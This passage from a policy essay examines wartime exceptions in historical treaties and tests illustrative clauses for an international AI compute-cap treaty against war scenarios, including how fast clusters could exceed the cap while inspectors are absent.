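The 1936 treaty also had an escalator clause, which looks better in hindsight. If a state outside the treaty built ships over the limit, the parties could raise the limit instead of abandoning it. In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships larger than 35,000 tons, and Britain, France and the United States raised their ceiling to 45,000. The parties still had a limit, and each knew what the others were allowed to build. But Japan was secretly building the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, and Western intelligence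 underestimated its size for most of the war. A raised limit restrains only the states that accept it, and they have to guess how far to raise it.

### Freedom of action under the Chicago Convention

The Chicago Convention of 1944 governs civil aviation. Under Article 89, the convention "shall not affect the freedom of action" of any party affected by a war, whether it is fighting or neutral. A party that declares a national emergency has the same freedom once it notifies the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A party affected by a war does not have to give notice. The article does not define war or specify when the freedom ends.

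A dispute between India and Pakistan shows why the missing end date matters. In 1971 hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore and burned it. India then closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft, which cut the direct route between the two halves of Pakistan. When Pakistan complained to the ICAO council, India argued, among other things, that their war of a few weeks in 1965 had suspended the convention between them, and that six years later it had still not properly revived. India relied on general international law, not on Article 89. In 1972 the International Court of Justice held by 14 votes to 2 that the council could hear the complaint, without deciding how the war had affected the convention.

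Article 89 does not excuse everything a state does during fighting. In May 2025 the ICAO council found that Russia had violated the convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014 over eastern Ukraine, where fighting had been going on for months. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

This kind of clause suits airspace because the usual wartime act is to close it, which other states see immediately and which can be reversed in a day. But if a government used its freedom of action to train an enormous model, other states would not see it, and the training could not be undone when the war ended. The clause also covers neutrals. If the United States and China had both joined an AI treaty and only one of them was at war, the other could say that the war affected it too and exceed the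 cap.

### The trade exception and the 2019 ruling on Russia

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain cases, including in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The exception also covers trade in arms, and in other goods that supply a military establishment directly or indirectly. The text does not require the member to give notice.

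Governments argued for decades over whether anyone could review a state's use of the exception. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports on security grounds, arguing that a neutral country needed its own shoe factories in a war. Nobody ruled on whether this was a proper use of the exception.

The first ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. From 2016 Russia had stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Russia replied that its security was for Russia alone to judge. The panel rejected that reply but still decided in Russia's favour. Its reasoning had three steps:

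1. Whether there is a war or an emergency is an objective fact that a panel can determine. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been in an emergency since 2014.
2. The state defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. The further a situation is from war, the more fully it must explain itself.
3. The state judges whether its action is necessary, provided the action has at least a plausible connection with those interests.

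The test constrains states somewhat. In 2020 another panel applied it and found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's quarrel with Qatar and its failure to prosecute a company that pirated a Qatari broadcaster's sports channels. In December 2022 panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not respond to a war or an emergency. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

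The panel in the Russian case also said that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. An aggressor can therefore rely on the exception in a crisis it has caused.

An AI treaty with this clause could stop the crudest abuses. A government could not exceed the cap during a tariff dispute and call it an emergency, or claim that its war required a larger model for writing advertisements. But almost any general-purpose model can plausibly be linked to defence, so in a real war the third step would allow most runs. Reviewers would also be too slow. In the Russian case, the panel reported two years after it was created, while a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed MIRI's cap in 28 hours. A drafter who borrows Article XXI should at least leave out the words on supplying a military establishment, since they apply in peacetime and general-purpose models serve military and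 civilian users alike.

### Nuclear fuel for submarines

States without nuclear weapons have to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, not military reactors, so paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement of 1972 (INFCIRC/153) lets a state take material out of inspection for a military use that the treaty allows, such as fuelling a submarine.

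The state must first inform the agency and confirm that it will not use the material for explosives. The two then agree on an arrangement that states, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances inspections will stop. The agency has to know the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material. It may negotiate over timing and reports, but it has no right to approve the military activity or learn secrets about it. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

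Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in 1987 and dropped the plan two years later. The issue came up again in 2021, when Australia agreed to acquire them with American and British help. Australia says it will use its own version of paragraph 14, receive the reactors as sealed units and neither enrich nor reprocess uranium. China objects that the drafters never meant the paragraph to cover a transfer of weapons-grade uranium from a nuclear power, and wants all the agency's members to decide the matter. Brazil, which is building a submarine, opened talks with the agency in 2022. No submarine has yet gone to sea on fuel that a state removed from inspection in this way, so the clause has not been tested on patrol or in war.

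Paragraph 14 releases a state from monitoring but not from the ban. An army would want something close to this from an AI treaty at the start of a war. It could declare that it was taking, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents out of monitoring to run existing models, and the treaty body would know the number of chips but not what the army asked the models. The training cap and the ban on superintelligence would still apply to those chips.

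The precedent fits less well when the chips come back, because inspectors can weigh returned uranium but cannot tell from a chip what it has run. The safe size of an exemption therefore depends on the cap. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 chips at full speed would need about 117 days to reach it. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24, an exemption could cover only about 100 chips to give the other parties the same 117 days, and so few chips would be nearly useless to an army at war. An army with several exempt sites could also connect them to reach the cap sooner. The drafter therefore has to choose between a strict cap and generous privacy for military computing.

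### The six clauses compared

| Clause | Who decides | Notice due | Does the exception end by itself? | How easily a state could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military exclusion (Council of Europe, EU, UN panel) | The state, by describing the activity as military | None | No, it also applies in peace | Very easily; "exclusively" closes part of the gap |
| Softer standard (Law of the Sea, Article 236) | The state that operates the vessel | None | Only when the vessel leaves government service | Easily for a cap, less so for testing and records |
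| Suspension (Washington, Article XXII; London, Article 24) | The state at war, then every other party | Before suspension in 1922; promptly in 1936 | With the hostilities in 1922; on an agreed date in 1936 | Harder, since it needs a war and a public notice |
| Freedom of action (Chicago, Article 89) | The state | None for a war; notice to the council for an emergency | The text does not say | Easily, including by neutrals |
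| Reviewable exception (GATT, Article XXI) | The state on necessity, a panel on whether there is an emergency | None | When the emergency does | Harder in peace, fairly easily in war |
| Removal from inspection (INFCIRC/153, paragraph 14) | The state on the use, the agency on the arrangement | Before removal | When the material returns to peaceful use | Hard to invoke on a pretext, but hard to check afterwards |

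None of these texts makes a state's wartime rights depend on who started the war. An aggressor could suspend the Washington treaty or use its freedom of action under the Chicago Convention on the same terms as its victim. A drafter could limit the exception to states acting in self-defence, but both sides would claim to be, and the UN Security Council could not settle the matter if one of them had a veto. It may be more practical to make the exception less valuable to an aggressor. If one party's suspension lets all the others suspend too, as the Washington treaty did once consultations had failed, a state gains little by starting a war to escape the cap. But a single border war could then end the limits for everyone.

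Notice of a suspension is valuable because it lets a state's rivals respond to a known change instead of a suspicion. Ukraine is said to have used mines for three years before it claimed a right to. If the mine ban had allowed suspension on notice, Ukraine might have been open about its use sooner, but the ban would also have been easier to set aside.

### Whether a wartime exception defeats the treaty

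Someone who wants an absolute clause can object that all these exceptions lift the limit when governments are most likely to race. War makes a better model more valuable and the enemy's data centres harder to see, and the exception then makes a training run above the limit lawful. The damage starts before the war, because if both sides know that the cap ends when fighting starts, each has a reason to keep the chips, data and engineers for an enormous run ready, and each will suspect the other of doing so. Such a treaty could leave two rivals prepared for a race in peacetime without any practice at avoiding it.

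The usual reply is that without an exception for war there may be no treaty. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* recounts that in February 2026 the United States and China refused to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. Governments may also join a treaty with no exception and read one into it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no exception for war, but during its negotiation the United States told its NATO allies that if they decided to go to war, "the treaty would no longer be controlling", so American plans to give them nuclear weapons in wartime could remain. An exception that one group of states has created for itself in this way requires no notice or review and has no end date.

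The reply is weaker than its supporters tend to think. The United States also rejected the UN's Global Dialogue in September 2025, even though the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that the United States objected to global governance as such, saying it would stifle innovation. Excluding military AI did not win over the country whose participation matters most. A treaty also doesn't need an exception to be popular. The Chemical Weapons Convention has none, yet it has 193 parties, as many as the Chicago Convention, which has one. States accepted the chemical ban because few of them expected to want the weapons.

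A wartime exception is most likely to persuade states to join if it covers something they expect to need in a war. The clearest examples are running existing models and hiding the location of chips from an enemy. The need for frontier training is less clear, since it depends on how long the war lasts and who the enemy is. The case for exempting superintelligence is very weak. If the treaty's supporters are right about the danger, a state that insists on being free to build it in wartime is rejecting the treaty's purpose, and its membership would be worth little to the others.

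The objection is also much stronger against some exceptions than others. It is close to decisive against a military exclusion or a general freedom of action, because both remove the cap along with everything else. It is very weak against a clause that keeps the cap in force but stops inspectors from visiting a military site, although nobody can then confirm compliance. The Washington treaty shows that parties can suspend most of their duties and keep the few that matter most.

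Raising the cap for a party at war is a middle option. A treaty could raise that party's limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP once it gives public notice, and raise its enemies' limit to match. This would give an army a reason to stay within the rules. The higher limit would be no easier to verify than the lower one. It would also let the party use ten times as much compute, bringing it closer to building a dangerous model, and nobody knows how large such a model would be.

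## A worked draft tested against a war

The illustrative clauses below give each treaty duty its own wartime rule. No government or group has proposed them. The rest of MIRI's draft would stay in place, including its inspections, the 16-chip threshold for declaring a cluster and the 12 months' notice required to leave.

### Illustrative clauses

- Preamble. The parties expect that some of them will fight wars, including against states that accept no limits on AI.
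- Article 1, ceiling. (1) Each party undertakes never under any circumstances, including in the exercise of the right of self-defence, to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence or to carry out a training run above 10^25 FLOP. (2) Each party shall use all means reasonably available to stop anyone else from doing so on territory it controls. (3) The technical body may lower the ceiling. Only an amendment that every party accepts may raise it.
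- Article 2, defence research. In peace and in war, a party may carry out a run between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP only if the technical body authorises it for testing the safety of AI models or developing protection against harmful AI systems. The run shall take place at one declared site of no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the party and the technical body shall control the model jointly.
- Article 3, reports. (1) Each party shall file a register of its chip clusters every 90 days. (2) A party in an armed conflict may withhold the location and condition of its clusters for as long as disclosure would expose them to attack. It shall file everything it withheld within 60 days of the end of the fighting. (3) In the meantime, it shall keep sealed logs for every cluster, with a copy at another site, and send the technical body a single hash of all the logs each week.
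- Article 4, existing models. Nothing in this treaty limits how armed forces run lawfully trained models, except models trained under Article 2.
- Article 5, absence of inspectors. (1) If fighting forces inspectors to leave a cluster, the party may go on running models there, but it shall first slow the connections between the chips to a speed that the technical body has set. (2) The party shall readmit inspectors within seven days after the technical body declares the site safe.
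- Article 6, breaches by others. No party's breach of this treaty releases another party from Article 1.

### Reasons and objections

The ceiling in Article 1 is ten times MIRI's cap, and models near that size already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download either. MIRI would still object to the higher number, because progress can come in jumps. By the estimate it cites, the transformer cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is equivalent to two years of ordinary gains. Paragraph 3 partly addresses this by letting the technical body lower the ceiling quickly. A defence ministry would probably object that the ceiling is too low and ask for 10^26.

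Article 2 applies in war but leaves out the absolute words, so an attacked state could still plead self-defence to justify a run of 3 × 10^24. The omission is deliberate, because it gives a losing government that wants a larger model a lesser rule to break before it reaches the ceiling. A critic would say that every state at war will make this plea within a month, so the real wartime cap is 10^25. That may well be right, and the parties should accept Article 2 only if they could tolerate an enemy with a model of that size.

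Article 3 allows a party to delay disclosing its register of sites because an enemy could use a current register as a target list. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified side agreement, but they were not at war with each other. The party sends one hash for all its sites because separate hashes would show the enemy which sites had stopped working. A critic would add a time limit, since the party itself judges how long disclosure would be dangerous. A neutral state could also hold the sealed register until the war ends.

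The freedom in Article 4 removes an army's strongest reason to break the treaty on the first day of a war. But MIRI's paper argues that once AI can substantially automate AI development, controls have to cover running models too. A narrower clause would allow the models to be used in military operations but not for research that the treaty restricts.

Article 5 replaces MIRI's rule that owners must switch off chips nobody can verify. According to MIRI's notes, training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a site with slow cables can run models but cannot train large ones. A party could put the fast cables back after the inspectors left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also lists distributed training, which spreads a run across separate sites, among the advances that could make verification much harder.

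### How fast a party could break the cap

The time a training run takes depends on four numbers:

time = cap ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it does about 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
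|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 70 hours | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 70 hours | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 70 hours |

MIRI calculates that 16 chips would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, instead of five, because it assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Those assumptions would make all the times in the table 60% shorter.

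The bottom row is no longer hypothetical. Epoch AI put the largest single site at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and projected 1.1 million for July. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that a whole site does not necessarily work on one training run, but a government at war could order the operator to use it that way.

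MIRI's deadlines are slow by comparison. A state has 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site, and in that time 100,000 chips could do 3.4 × 10^24 operations, more than three times MIRI's cap. A hidden site would probably be smaller, and with 10,000 chips it would get about a third of the way to the cap in that time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets officials watch the site during the wait and search people and vehicles as they leave, but someone could still send a finished model out over a network cable.

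In the 90 days between two registers, 100,000 chips could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another. They could complete twelve in the 12 months it takes to withdraw lawfully. A party in a hurry could therefore violate the treaty long before it could lawfully withdraw.

MIRI's draft relies mainly on continuous monitoring at declared sites, which would catch most of this in peacetime. In a war, monitoring may stop, and a long enough break would give a party time to finish a forbidden training run. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents that would take for breaks of different lengths. The break in the last row is about as long as inspectors have been shut out of Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

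| Break in inspection | Chips needed for 10^24 | Chips needed for 10^25 | Chips needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29,000 | 290,000 | 2.9 million |
| 30 days | 970 | 9,700 | 97,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 17 months | 57 | 570 | 5,700 |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the FLOP threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". MIRI's cap is past that point if inspectors leave for a month, because a party with a thousand chips in one place could exceed the cap in that time. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would hold for the month against any site with fewer than about 97,000 chips, but it would allow runs a hundred times larger than MIRI's cap does. A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach the illustrative ceiling of 10^25 FLOP in less than three days, leaving the other parties no more warning than that. Inspectors could not return in time, so in wartime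 the ceiling would depend on slow cables, sealed logs and the party's own fear of superintelligence.

### A non-party attacks a party

Suppose that State N, which never joined the treaty, invades State A, which did. Articles 3 and 4 immediately allow A to run every model it has, adapt them within the post-training cap and stop telling anyone where its data centres are. Article 1 still forbids A from exceeding the ceiling, even if N is training a larger model.

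A might argue that N's progress was a fundamental change of circumstances. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* says parties would likely make this plea if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than they have. The preamble weakens A's plea because it shows that A joined expecting to face such an enemy.

If A exceeded the ceiling, the first sign might be a missing weekly hash or an engineer who talked. A's allies would be best placed to notice but might prefer not to look. The logs could expose the run after the war if A had kept them honestly.

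The draft fails A if the war is long and N has plenty of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that stops developing AI while a rival six months behind carries on. At first the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap narrows. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and after two years the rival could close the same gap in 5.7 months.

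These figures come from an invented scenario in which computing capacity doubles every six months, but they still show a flaw in a fixed notice period. A needs 12 months to leave the treaty lawfully, so in the treaty's third year N could draw level about six months before A could lawfully respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* prefers four months' notice, which would fit within the 5.7 months. That is not unusually short, since more than a quarter of the 86 agreements in a study the paper cites had shorter notice periods.

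Slowing the growth in chips would also help. MIRI's paper lets the treaty's council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, and both versions presume that parties will refuse to sell chips to non-parties. Neither measure would do much about a stockpile N built before the war.

### Two parties fight each other

If States C and D are both parties and go to war, Article 1 binds both, and Article 6 prevents either from citing the other's breaches as a release from its own obligations. Both may keep running their models and may withhold their registers. The laws of war, not the treaty, determine whether they may bomb each other's data centres.

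The inspectors would have to come from neutral countries, because C would be unlikely to admit D's nationals, who under MIRI's paper might be approving C's training runs. Neutral inspectors could at least stay at sites far from the fighting.

Neither side would have long to react to a breach. With 100,000 chips, C could pass the ceiling in 70 hours, between weekly hashes. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind but with as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the main example, where the rival is weaker, doubling the resources needed for monitoring makes the agreement unsustainable from the start. The model counts only these resources, not the danger of showing an enemy where one's sites are, which is probably the greater drawback in a war.

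The usual deterrent to cheating, the threat that other states will disable the cheater's data centres, is also much weaker in war. If D is already trying to destroy C's data centres to weaken C's army, C faces little extra danger from a forbidden training run.

The draft is weakest here. If C and D both believe that superintelligence would destroy them, they may still respect that part of Article 1. But C has a military reason to go ahead with a run of 3 × 10^25 to improve its air defences, and little chance of being caught before the run ends.

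### A strike drives the inspectors out

Armed forces now attack data centres. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" and that a drone had landed near a third in Bahrain (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting caused water damage. Egypt Independent reported that by August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region (*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, 2026).

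Iran had published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to hit, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. After striking the Bahrain site again on 21 July, Iran said Amazon supplied cloud computing to American military intelligence. Outsiders could not easily check this, because one building can hold both military and commercial data. Article 4 could make the problem worse, since armies that are allowed to run models anywhere give their enemies a reason to treat every data centre as military.

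None of these sites had treaty inspectors, but the attacks suggest what would happen to one that did. Suppose a missile hits a declared cluster of 100,000 chips in State A and the inspectors leave. Under Article 5, A may keep running models on the surviving chips once it has slowed the connections between them. It may also move chips to safety and report the move afterwards, as MIRI's rule on emergency transfers allows. Its software can move faster than its chips. In March Amazon told customers to shift their work to other regions, and an army would do the same, so within hours the inspectors would no longer know what each site was running.

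Strike damage may last much longer than the seven days that Article 5 gives a party to readmit inspectors. Six months after the first strikes, Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon also said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Sealed logs stored only at a struck site would be lost in the same way, which is why Article 3 requires a second copy. Logs not yet copied when the missile hit would still be lost, along with any evidence of a run in the site's last hours.

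A dishonest party could also hide chips in the wreckage. Satellite images showed extensive damage to Amazon's site in Bahrain, but such images do not show how many chips survived. If A reported 2,000 chips destroyed and secretly salvaged half of them, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days and the ceiling in under ten months. Under MIRI's rule, broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so the missing chips would still be counted, but inspectors would still have to find them.

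Precautions taken in good faith could also look like cheating. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates has considered putting data centres underground. A bunker protects chips from drones but also hides them from satellites, and MIRI's Article X prohibits deliberate concealment that hinders other states' surveillance. A drafter could allow underground sites if the party declares them before building and lets inspectors install cameras before it switches on the chips.

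Little of this equipment would be ready if the parties waited for a war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if they had physical access. Basic versions of better methods would take months, and sturdier ones a few years, if a government made them a priority. Article 5 works only if the slow cables and logging equipment are already in the building when the missile lands. Even then, A could refuse to readmit inspectors, as Iran has done, and the draft has no way to compel A to let them in.

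### A party says it needs a run above the cap

Finally, suppose State E, which is losing a war, announces that it must train a model with 10^26 FLOP to survive. Article 1 forbids the run, and no official has the power to approve it.

MIRI's web version is looser here. Its director-general may change the training caps immediately if "inaction poses a security risk", and the change lasts 30 days before the council has to approve it. MIRI presumably meant this power for lowering a cap in an emergency, but the text does not limit it to that. If the director-general raised the cap for 30 days, E would have just enough time to reach 10^26, which takes 100,000 chips 29 days. Article 1(3) therefore lets the technical body lower the ceiling but not raise it.

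E has two lawful options, and neither would help it much. It could apply under Article 2 for a smaller run to protect its networks against AI-driven cyberattacks. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP at a site with 1,000 chips would take about 146 days, which is fine for research but slow for a country that expects to lose by winter. Or it could withdraw, but it would have to wait 12 months and, under MIRI's terms, give up its large clusters before leaving.

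So E might announce a breach and go ahead. Inspectors would not be needed to discover it, but MIRI's paper concedes that its methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. Under the web version's rules for disputes, E would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. By the fifth day, 100,000 chips would have done 1.7 × 10^25 operations and passed the ceiling. The council could then call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which might mean bombing E while it was already being bombed in the war.

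The absolute wording also rules out one response that might have deterred E. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own development, and the prospect of this helps deter cheating. Articles 1 and 6 forbid the other parties from restarting development above the ceiling. A critic would let them answer a confirmed breach with runs of the same size.

Whether that is wise depends on what E's run produces. If the result is only a better military model, parties that kept to the ceiling have fallen behind and gained nothing. If it is a superintelligence that nobody can control, building another would protect no one, and a false alarm could start the race the treaty exists to prevent. The draft leaves some room for a response below the ceiling, through the plea of self-defence that Article 2 does not exclude, but none above it.
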